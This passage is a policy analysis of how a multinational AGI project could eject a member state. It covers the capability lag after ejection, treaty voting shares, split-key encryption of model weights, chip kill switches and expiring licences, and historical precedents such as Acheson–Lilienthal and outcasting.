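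The most extreme estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3% on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on another index. Either result could reflect the choice of benchmark, and the second index had recently changed its method.

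A lag that stays near half a year means that r has been close to 1, despite the shortage of chips. Companies that are behind keep pace partly by reading published research, hiring people, distilling the leaders' models and renting foreign chips. An ejected state would have the same sources unless the project guarded its secrets much better than companies do. The model above ignores these sources. If the project's advances reach outsiders after about six months, the state's lag can't grow much beyond six months. With r at one third, it would reach that limit nine months after ejection and then stop growing.

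The United States has tried to close two of these channels, so Chinese companies are now a test of what happens when a laggard loses some of its continuing access. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use American computing power in foreign data centres above the equivalent of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had already become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it may now appear in 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. One of them said that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely.

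That is the closest thing available to an estimate of r. If each release brings the same improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases halves Moonshot's pace, so r would be at most one half and could plausibly be one third. But this is one company's expectation, reported secondhand, and Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its chips, mostly abroad.

Moonshot is also looking for replacements. According to the same report, it is trying to rent chips in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models. In July it denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. An ejected state would look for replacements too, and could find them more easily if the project had capable competitors.

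The weights and know-how an ejected state kept would give it a good start, but its pace after that would probably depend more on its computing power than on anything it had taken with it. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up. Inventing better methods doesn't favour the company with fewer chips, because testing new ideas takes chips too. Copying the leaders' methods helps, but a new training run still takes perhaps three months, during which the leaders move on, and they can copy in return. Distillation, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, may have the same effect as having several times more computing power, though probably not ten times more. Epoch concludes that computing power is the biggest factor, but says its evidence is limited.

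A state six or eight months behind may still have most of what it wants. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. An old model also becomes cheaper to use. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best available performance within a year or less. A government could use what it kept for years to run its tax office or write software. The lag matters most where the state competes directly with the remaining members, as in war, espionage or export markets.

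### When the model already held is dangerous enough

If a capability is dangerous in itself, the level of the ejected state's models matters more than their gap with the project's. Suppose a model can help with some kind of attack once it reaches a certain level on the scale. A state whose models are already above that level keeps the capability however far the project pulls ahead. If its models are 5 points below, it would have reached that level in four months as a member, at 15 points a year. On its own, at a third of that pace (r = 1/3), it would take twelve months, so ejection delays it by eight months.

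Cyberattacks are the best-documented example. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser through flaws that its developers had fixed in published code but not yet in the version on users' computers. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model, half a year behind the best closed ones.

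The gap still helps in cybersecurity, because the remaining members could use their better models to find and fix flaws first. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Six months is not long for a hospital or a power company to replace old software, but it is better than none. Better models may help much less against a biological weapon. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and defenders would have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes time however good their models are.

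Today's open models have limits. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. An AGI project would by definition aim to build something much more capable than these, so a model that an ejected member took with it could be far more dangerous than GLM-5.3.

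### When the copied models do the research

The model of the gap also fails if the copied AI systems can do AI research themselves. The state would then no longer need many skilled researchers, and the pace of its research would depend on how many copies it could run, and therefore on its chips.

In an extreme case, an ejected member seizes the chips it hosts, a share s of the project's total. If progress is proportional to the chips doing research, and the undivided project would improve at 15 points a year, the ejected state improves at 15s points a year and the remaining project at 15(1 − s). The gap between them grows at 15(1 − 2s) points a year.

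| Share of the project's chips that the state seizes | Project's pace | State's pace | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 11.25 points | 3.75 points | Project leads by 7.5 points |
| One half | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | None |
| Two thirds | 5 points | 10 points | State leads by 5 points |

An ejected state that hosted a quarter of the chips would improve its AI at a third of the project's pace, as in the first example. One that hosted more than half would overtake the members that ejected it.

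AI progress is probably not proportional to computing power today, because if it were, Chinese companies with a tenth of the computing power would be much further behind. Human researchers and borrowed ideas still contribute a lot. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI to speed up AI research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. Models have improved considerably since then, so that estimate may already be too low.

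Once AI greatly speeds up research, a small lead can grow by itself, because better models are better at research. Epoch AI expects this to help companies that can run more copies of the best models, and it could widen the gap even if the difference in chips stayed the same. Both sides would have the same models on the day of ejection, so the side with more chips would gain an early lead and then extend it. That would usually be the project, but if it were the ejected state, the remaining members might never catch up.

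The chips an ejected state held outside the project would also matter. American companies control so much of the world's AI computing power that the United States could probably outpace the other members even if it hosted none of the project's data centres. A small member could fall far behind within a year if it had no large stock of chips and no other supplier willing to sell to it.

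## How would proposed AGI projects stop a member from walking off with the models?

A project can't take back a copy of its model weights, so most published designs rely on keeping members from getting a working copy, or on controlling the chips that would run one. They include much less about how members would decide to remove another member.

The most concrete design is the draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the Oxford research group Forethought, which calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence with each other (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other states, including China, could buy in later. Members would promise not to train models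 with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* presents its plan as work in progress, with many of the specifics expected to be wrong. A footnote in the newsletter version adds that the author has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The draft is still useful because it is specific enough to test.

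### A treaty with no way to remove a member

The draft lists the "major decisions" that need more than a simple majority. One is "whether a potential member should be excluded from membership", even if it is willing to pay and follow the rules. Another is whether a non-member is "in good standing", meaning it has not trained models above the limit without permission or attacked a member. But no clause lets the members suspend or remove a state that has already joined. The draft also doesn't explain how a state would leave, or what would happen to its investment.

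The members could probably improvise a way to expel a state. Enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty both count as major decisions, so a large enough majority could write an expulsion clause and then use it. It could also claim that the power to enforce includes the power to expel, much as the OAS excluded Cuba without an expulsion clause. The same majority could then declare the expelled state not in good standing. The state would lose its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and its trade in AI products. It would also lose the members' promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, which might worry its government more than the other losses.

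The draft covers only some of the conduct that leads other organisations to suspend members. Good standing depends on how a member trains AI and whether it commits aggression, not on how its government treats its own citizens. A member that dismantled its democracy but kept to the computing limit would break no rule. This may be deliberate, since Forethought wants China to join.

The original Intelsat could remove member states. Under its permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, the assembly of member states could treat a state that breached its obligations as having withdrawn.

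The draft's expiry date could also give members a way to drop an unwanted partner. The treaty is interim, and members must agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The others could then leave that member out of the new treaty without voting to remove it. Five years after AGI is probably too late for this to matter much. A treaty that lapsed every year or two would give members more chances to do this, but it would also give the United States more chances to leave.

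### Who could outvote whom

Votes are proportional to equity. The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. The project reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, and later members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The treaty text requires only two thirds of the votes.

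The holders other than the United States have at most 48%, so they could not reach the two thirds needed to remove it or pass any other major decision it opposed.

Barring the United States from voting on its own case, as the EU does with an accused state, might still not be enough to remove it. The other members would hold 48 points, and removal would need 32 of them. The other founders have 15 and the countries in good standing have 10, so even if they all agreed, they would need 7 more points from states that had bought in later. China could be the largest of these.

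Which members the United States could remove depends on who has bought the 23%. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, so equity that is unsold or held by companies is not counted in a vote.

| Who can vote | Points that vote | US share | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and states that have bought the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
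| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last row is possible because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the 10% for countries in good standing may bring them profits but no votes.

Under the treaty text, the United States could start out able to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to remove any member. It would lose this power once other states had bought more than 1 point, or more than 11 points if countries in good standing cannot vote.

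If states bought the whole 23%, the United States would need 14.7 points from others. The eight other founders have 15, so the nine founders together could barely remove a state that had joined later, and would fall just short of removing one of their own. If the eight hold equal shares of about 1.9 points each, the United States and the seven remaining founders would have 65.1% and need another 1.5 points from outside the founding group.

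The summary also requires six founders to agree, which would protect the allies much better. The United States would need the support of five other founders to expel any member, however the shares were divided, and a founder backed by three others could not be expelled. A real treaty based on the draft should restore that requirement.

These rules are fairly close to what the United States accepted in 1964. According to Forethought, it began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%, but important decisions needed 12.5 points more than the US share. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever. A removal clause could also lower its threshold after a waiting period, but this would only help the United States against its allies, because the other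 members would still have only 48% of the votes.

In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought deliberately accepts this imbalance. It proposes giving the allies real influence over a few decisions and letting the United States run the project day to day, because the United States would be unlikely to join on other terms. Protection against the United States therefore has to come from something other than the allies' votes.

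### Splitting the key nine ways

Part of that protection is threshold encryption. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights so that only two thirds of the founders, acting together, could unlock them. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. With nine founders and a threshold of six, it works like this:

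1. The project encrypts the weights with a single key K, a very long random number. Anyone may store the encrypted file, because it is useless without K.
2. A computer hides K in a random curve, f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵. It gives the first founder the value f(1), the second founder f(2), and so on up to f(9). It then erases K and the curve.
3. To unlock the weights, six founders combine their values. Six points are enough to work out a curve of this type, and K is its value at x = 0. Five points fit a different curve for every possible K, so five founders learn nothing at all.

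A smaller case shows why this works. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover the number 7. A straight line starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step, and the three people receive its values after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. The holders of 10 and 16 can calculate the slope, (16 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3, and subtract it from 10 to get 7. The holder of 10 alone can't find the starting number, because lines of any slope pass through a single point. Real systems do the same calculation with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that nobody can infer anything about the secret from the size of their share.

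Any six of the nine founders can unlock the model, and any four can keep it locked by refusing to help. The United States has one share, like everyone else, so its partners could unlock the model without it or stop it from unlocking the model. Sharing the keys therefore gives the allies some of the power over the United States that they lack under the voting rules.

When the members eject a founder, they have to replace the shares, because the ejected state can keep a copy of its old one. Two thirds of the eight remaining founders rounds up to six, so the threshold stays the same. The eight then make new shares from a new curve, which cryptographers have known how to do since the 1990s without putting the key back together. Each holder splits its share into pieces and passes them to the others, who combine the pieces into new shares that don't work with the old ones.

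The eight must also delete their old shares. The ejected state needs only five of these besides its own, so at least four of the eight must delete theirs. Nobody can prove they have deleted a share, so a careful project would encrypt the weights again under a new key and use new keys for every later model. The ejected state would have no share of the new keys. If it had kept a copy of the old encrypted file, it could still open that file with the help of five careless or disloyal founders.

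The scheme can also lock out the loyal members. If four founders left with their shares, the remaining five could not open models they had helped pay for.

The larger weakness is that threshold encryption protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Chips have to decrypt them to run the model, because calculating directly on encrypted data is still far too slow for models of this size. Whenever six founders agree to use a model, every data centre that runs it has a working copy in its chips. The company hired to train the model needs the weights decrypted for months. Copying 750 gigabytes, the size estimated earlier for one large model, takes ten minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and a state that has copied the decrypted weights no longer needs anyone's key to use them.

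Engineers can make this copying harder by keeping the weights inside a protected part of the hardware, which decrypts data only internally and can prove to outsiders what software it is running. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer this feature, called confidential computing. But chipmakers designed it mainly to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company, and a government can take the machine into a laboratory. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware. They also used the keys to get around Nvidia's checks.

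*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites research suggesting that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years. It recommends keeping them in a few places, under security that another party can check, because the thief may be an insider, such as the government hosting an AGI project's data centre. Members could also remove the protection themselves, since the draft lets them release a model's weights by a two-thirds vote.

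### Kill switches and expiring licences

If a member does take the weights, the project can still try to control the chips. Forethought's proposal would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in the territory of other founders, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founders can use. The switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once it has AGI, and Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept them.

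The draft doesn't settle whether one founder could use the switches alone. If so, any of nine governments could stop the project. If each had a 2% chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance that at least one did would be about 17% a year (1 − 0.98⁹). If six founders had to act together, accidents and blackmail would be much less likely, but an American takeover would succeed if just three other founders refused to act. Under either rule, the members would have to cancel an ejected founder's access before telling it about the decision, or it might use the switch in revenge.

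Forethought also mentions a milder variant, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would limit the damage a vengeful member could do, but it would also give the allies less leverage over the United States. If ownership followed equity, they could destroy at most 48% of the chips.

All these switches depend on a signal reaching the chips, or on somebody at the site being free to act. A host government that has decided to seize a data centre can cut the network cable or arrest the person with the button. An expiring licence avoids this problem, because the chips stop working unless permission keeps arriving:

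1. The manufacturer builds into each chip a way of checking a digital signature, and a clock or counter that the owner cannot reset.
2. The members sign a licence that lets the chip work for a limited time, such as 30 days, or for a limited number of calculations.
3. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence is used up.
4. An ejected member gets no more licences, and its chips stop.

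The members can split the power to sign licences the same way they split the key to the weights, so that each licence needs the approval of six founders. A host that cut the cable would only stop its own supply of licences.

With 30-day licences, an ejected state could keep using its chips for 15 days on average, and for up to 30 if it had just renewed. That is far more time than it would need to copy the weights. The licences' expiry could still badly damage its AI programme, but only if it had no other chips.

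None of this was ready in 2026. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, after Chinese regulators questioned it about its exports. In December Reuters reported that the company had developed optional software that could help locate a chip, which is not the same as being able to turn it off. Manufacturers would also have to replace the millions of chips already in use, because they can't add a secure lock to hardware designed without one.

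The nearest working example of a remote shutoff comes from chipmaking. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, if China invaded. ASML could also stop those machines by withholding its engineers, who have to maintain them constantly, whereas an AI chip can run for years without its manufacturer's help.

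In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that states cannot yet stop each other's AI development by withholding keys. He therefore expects that a great power that signs an agreement will comply mainly for the sake of its reputation.

| Safeguard | What it protects | How an ejected member could get round it | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split key | Stored weights | Copying the weights while the model runs | The mathematics is proven, but the hardware that has to hold the unlocked weights is not secure against a state |
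| Kill switch | Chips in the project's data centres | Blocking the signal or seizing the controls | Simple versions, such as cutting the power, are possible but depend on the host |
| Expiring licence | Any chip built with the lock | Breaking the lock or using other chips | Not available in commercial AI chips |

### What the other proposals do about a breach

Several other proposals would limit AI development instead of sharing it, so there would be fewer secrets to guard. They include more detail on members that break the rules or leave.

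The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs. If the coalition's Executive Council finds a violation, the council can "require relinquishment of AI hardware", call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

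The articles on disputes, protective actions and withdrawal do not mention expulsion. Expelling an offender would make little sense, since it would free that state from the ban, and the coalition aims to keep every state bound by the rules. But a surprise inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

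A range of penalties is useful because members can break an agreement in small ways. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that defection can be anything from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. If expulsion were the only penalty in the treaty, the other members would have no suitable response to a refused inspection.

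Scher and colleagues also have the strictest rule on leaving. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". During that year it must transfer its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them "permanently inoperable", and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards. The IAEA's right to recover what it had supplied achieved little in North Korea, and this clause goes further by covering equipment the departing state bought itself. The clause would probably work only on a state that feared the protective actions.

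Scher and colleagues also discuss switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips, licences that need approval from several countries, and moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. They left all three out of the draft to keep its deterrents minimal. They think such tools might need only "a little technological investment", but elsewhere they warn that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, they would rely on on-site inspectors or on switching the chips off. The warning is more convincing, because a lock has to withstand a government that can work on the chip for as long as it likes.

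Other drafts have shorter notice periods. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) allows withdrawal with six months' notice. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly started to catch up.

A member leaving a joint project would still see the project's secrets during its notice period. The treaty should therefore end the member's access on the day it gives notice but keep its duties in force, just as Russia's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights continued for six months.

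The clearest threat of expulsion is in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI. The United States and its allies would form a club to regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and control exports of chips. States that broke the rules would "risk being expelled from Chips for Peace and thus cut off" from advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe describes inspections and mutual reviews to detect violations, but not who would vote on expulsion or by what majority.

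O'Keefe recognises that a state might "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as weights and computing power. He calls for arrangements that would help poorer members and survive their defection, but does not say what these would be. His list of possible benefits includes cash, subsidised use of the models and dedicated computing capacity. A project can stop cash payments and access to the models in a day, so these would be safer to share than data centres in a member's territory.

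*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a project that would give members very little to take. One secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, would do all the world's most advanced AI research. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty, and agree not to work on similar projects after leaving. The consortium would check research before sharing it even with member states, which would mainly receive finished products such as medicines. An ejected member would be left with whatever its scientists remembered, as the British were after Los Alamos.

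Hausenloy and colleagues would impose export controls on "non-compliant signatory countries", which punishes members without removing them. They leave the rules for enforcing their ban on outside development to others, and their four principles (exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective) do not include a way to remove a member. Their plan would also require a great deal of trust in the host, because if Singapore's government, or a stronger power that occupied the country, took over the site, it would have all the chips and models.

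A "CERN for AI" would be a shared laboratory run by its member states. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, would confine the riskiest AI it allows to an international joint lab. It suggests an "adjudication mechanism to settle disputes", which could rule on a breach but would not by itself decide which members stay in the lab.

CERN's convention lets two thirds of all member states end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations, and each state has one vote. Under the same rule, six votes in a nine-member project would be enough to remove any member, including the United States. The United States would probably not join a project in which New Zealand's vote counted as much as its own.

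*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes leaving AGI to private companies with shareholders all over the world. A government would be a shareholder, with a possible limit of around 20% for any one country. The government would have no membership to lose and no right to the weights. Taking away its shares would be the kind of expropriation that Bostrom wants to prevent.

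Bostrom would spread the data centres over several countries, partly as a safeguard, so that other governments could seize those on their territory if the United States broke its promises. An ally that seized one would be doing the same thing as a member walking off with the models, so a treaty would need somebody both sides trusted to decide whether a seizure was a response to broken promises.

### Two answers from 1946

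Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear energy. In March 1946 the United States published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs.

The authority would spread these plants among many countries. A government could still seize the ones on its soil, but it would gain little advantage because other countries would have their own. Everyone would notice the seizure and have time to respond. The report did not propose any punishment.

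Spreading the plants out would be a good model for an AGI project's chips. If each of nine founders hosted a ninth of them, a founder that seized its share would improve its AI an eighth as fast as the other eight together, assuming progress is proportional to chips. Forethought's draft would put half of the chips where the United States could seize them by itself.

The same approach would make the weights less safe. A government that seizes a data centre gets the entire model, whereas seizing a uranium plant gave it only that plant. Every additional site therefore gives another government the chance to take the model. A project could compromise by keeping its newest models in one or two guarded places and running only older ones elsewhere, but members that hosted only the older models would get less from belonging.

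The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also relied on a technical safeguard. It said the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes, which would make them very hard to use in a bomb. This was much too hopeful for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from plutonium of a lower grade than weapons normally use. The designers of an AGI project would take a similar risk if they relied on chip licences to make it safe to spread data centres widely.

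President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch thought the plan needed penalties. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and it wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but they stalled in the Security Council.

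Acheson had opposed Baruch's change. He argued that punishing a great power would mean war, and that no voting rule would make that any easier. His objection applies to Forethought's draft too. The allies could ask for a clause barring the United States from voting on its own removal, but half of the project's chips would still be on American soil, so the clause would do little unless the allies could also turn those chips off.

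## Would the other members carry out a threat to eject?

A rule for ejecting members, however it is worded, deters misconduct only if governments expect the others to use it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett treats a threat as credible only if the countries that have to carry out the punishment would rather do so than overlook the breach, both individually and as a group.

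For a joint AGI project, a credible threat to eject a member needs four things:

1. The other members can withhold something the state wants.
2. Losing it would hurt the state's government more than the misconduct would benefit it.
3. The other members would be better off ejecting the state than tolerating what it does.
4. The state's government believes that they would act.

Suppose a government expects to gain G from misconduct and to lose L if the other members eject it, and believes they will do so with probability p. The threat deters the government if pL is greater than G. If G is 30 and L is 100, p has to be above 30%. But if the government can copy most of what it wants beforehand, L might fall to 40, and p would have to be above 75%. Copying weakens the threat even if the other members are determined to carry it out.

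### Enforcing rules by shutting a state out

In *Outcasting*, the Yale legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use that term for this kind of enforcement, which denies offenders the benefits of cooperation and membership without using physical force. Medieval Iceland enforced its law this way, and the medieval Church did so through excommunication. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that international law now relies on outcasting almost everywhere.

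Outcasting is strongest when the excluding countries alone provide the benefit. Members of the Universal Postal Union can simply stop delivering an offender's mail. It is weaker when the offender has to cooperate in its own exclusion. Under a treaty on pollution from ships, a port should stop a substandard tanker from sailing, but if the crew ignores the order, the port has to use force. An AGI project could stop sending new models and chips whenever it liked, but it might need force to shut down a data centre on the offender's territory if the offender refused to cooperate.

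Members can exclude a state only from some kinds of benefit. Barrett's model covers public goods, such as a stable climate, from which no country can shut out another. Suppose each country gives up 2.5 to cooperate, and each one that cooperates adds 1 to every country's benefit. If one country cheats, the others can punish it only by no longer cooperating themselves, which leaves everyone with nothing. In a group of three, the remaining two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by continuing to cooperate, so they would rather stop, and their threat is credible. In a group of nine, the remaining eight would each get 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, so they would keep cooperating and leave the cheating unpunished.

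A group that can shut out the cheat avoids this problem, because the rest can go on cooperating with each other. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) points out that the popular theory that cooperation depends on a dominant state has to assume that the benefits are public goods. If members can reserve the benefits for themselves, each state has its own reason to contribute its share and follow the rules. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, therefore expect states to restrict membership more tightly when the temptation to cheat is stronger. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, deliberately created such a benefit by letting members trade certain chemicals with each other but not with outsiders. A member that breaks the rules can lose that right.

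Members of an AGI project could withhold new models, new research and chips from a state they ejected, but not any weights it had already copied or the benefits of a world in which the project had developed AI safely.

### A member cancels its elections

Suppose a project has nine founding countries, and six must agree to eject a member. One founder, a middle-sized democracy, hosts a fifth of the project's chips. The largest founder hosts half, and the other seven share the remaining 30%. The newest models run in every data centre. The president of the middle-sized country expects to lose the next election and then face trial for corruption, so he declares an emergency and cancels the vote.

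Ejection would do great harm to an authoritarian leader's country over several years, but losing power could put him in prison within months, so the threat is unlikely to move him directly. It might work on his generals, ministers and business allies, who would also lose the project's benefits and may not be facing prison themselves.

The other governments probably wouldn't eject his country at this stage. The project would lose a fifth of its chips, no other country is under attack, and six votes would be hard to find. The EU's governments never even voted in the Council on whether Hungary was at clear risk of breaching EU values. But tolerating the president would create a problem that the EU's governments did not face. His police could use the project's models to read private messages and identify protesters, so the other members would be supplying the tools of repression.

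The other members have options that would hurt them less than ejecting a country, so threats to use them are more credible. They could stop running the newest models in the offending member's data centres, deny its security services access to the models and send all new chips elsewhere. If the project doubled its stock of chips over the next year and put none of the new ones in that country, the country's share would fall from 20% to 10%. Ejecting it would then deprive the project of 10% of its computing power instead of 20%.

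The president would notice all this. He might use the year to copy the models he can still reach, call his researchers home and look for another chip supplier. Or he might hold the election after all, if the others have said clearly that this would restore his access.

### Then it masses troops on a border

A year later the president sends a large army to the border of a neighbouring country. Tolerating him is now much more dangerous for the other members, because his army could use the project's models to find targets, plan operations and attack computer networks. Ejecting him would also do them less harm than before if they spent the year moving capacity elsewhere. Six votes now look possible, and would be likely after an invasion. The Council of Europe suspended Russia within a day of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

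But the threat has to work before he invades. If he expects the war to last three months, then even if his AI programme made no progress during it, he would end the war with models only three months behind the project's. That would matter a lot if AI were improving extremely fast, but at the pace of 2026 it probably wouldn't decide a war. The larger losses would come later, so the threat is most likely to deter a government that expects to be in power for years and cares about the economy.

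The other members' response to the cancelled election now affects how he judges the threat. If they ejected him then, they have little left to take away. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma under military rule, which was already so isolated that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. They write that "it is impossible to further outcast a voluntary outcast". If the other members did nothing, he has little reason to believe them now. A smaller penalty that left him most of his access would have shown that they were willing to act, while keeping ejection in reserve.

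The president can also threaten to retaliate by seizing the data centres if the others cut him off. As long as he hopes to remain a member, he would lose hosting payments and any future deliveries by seizing them. Once the others have ejected him, he has no reason to hold back. They would therefore do better to suspend him first and name the terms on which he could return, such as pulling back his troops and holding an election with foreign observers.

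Governments that agree a member deserves punishment may each want another government to bear the cost. Hathaway and Shapiro propose making outcasting mandatory when it is costly. After two airliners were bombed over Scotland and the Sahara, the UN Security Council ordered all members to impose sanctions on Libya, which eventually handed over the suspects. A project's treaty could suspend a member's access automatically if its troops invaded another country.

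Someone would still have to declare that an invasion had happened, and governments can avoid doing so. American law required the United States to cut off aid to a country after a coup, but when Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, the Obama administration decided that it did not have to say whether a coup had taken place.

### Copying before the vote

A fair ejection warns the state that it is coming, because the other members have to give notice, present evidence, hear the government's defence and vote. International organisations have taken about a day at their fastest, but a state needs only minutes to copy a large model. While it waits, it could also collect answers from models that it can use only remotely. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would need less than five days to collect about 4 billion tokens, which is enough to distil a model like DeepSeek-R1.

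Faster voting can keep the president from getting what he doesn't have yet, including the next model, new chips, remote access and licences that have to be renewed. It wouldn't protect the weights, because he chooses when to cancel the election and can copy them the week before. Only advance precautions, such as split keys or keeping the newest models out of his country, could protect them.

The notice periods in some proposals would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues give a departing state 12 months, during which it must help the others certify that it cannot develop dangerous AI afterwards. That could work for a state that left in good faith, but a state that had secretly copied the models would have no reason to help. Placing data centres in third countries, an option they left out of their draft, would protect the chips from sudden seizure but would do nothing about copied weights.

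The project could instead freeze a member's access immediately and judge the case afterwards. An independent panel could hear both sides during the freeze, which might lapse after two weeks unless a majority extended it. The procedure would give the member no warning, although the member could still guess from the news that a freeze was coming.

A quick freeze would also be easy to abuse. It would free computing power for everyone else and hold back a commercial competitor, and a powerful member could use it to win an unrelated dispute. In the Greenland dispute, freezing the European allies' access to the best AI would have put far more pressure on them than the threat of tariffs did. Hathaway and Shapiro recognise that outcasting can be too attractive, and suggest requiring a ruling from a neutral body or a penalty proportionate to the harm. A ruling also slows retaliation and makes the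 offender less likely to treat its exclusion as a breach of the rules. But the project can't delay at the start, so the ruling would have to come after the freeze.

The number of members needed to start a freeze greatly affects the risk of abuse. Suppose each of nine members has a 1% chance a year of wanting to freeze any particular other member for a bad reason. If one member can start a freeze alone, there are 72 possible pairs of accuser and accused, and the chance of at least one wrongful freeze in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 52%. If two members have to agree, it falls to about 2%. Real governments influence each other, so 2% is too low, but requiring two accusers would still prevent many abuses and might delay a justified freeze by only a few hours.

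Limiting what the freeze covers would also reduce the damage when the accusers are wrong. The freeze could stop new models and chip deliveries while letting hospitals and companies keep the services they already use. Without that limit, members would keep their own spare chips and models in case the others turned on them, and the project would have less control over AI development. Hathaway and Shapiro warn that too much outcasting can bring down the system it is supposed to enforce.

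### What ejection would cost the others

The most serious drawback of ejecting a member is creating a rival that no longer has to follow the project's safety rules. Koremenos and colleagues say a practical reason to let more states in is that excluded states may evade or undermine the rules. Forethought wants the project to have a big enough lead to stop and deal with dangers, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. An ejected state with a copy of the newest model would start out level with the project, which could then not pause at all without falling behind.

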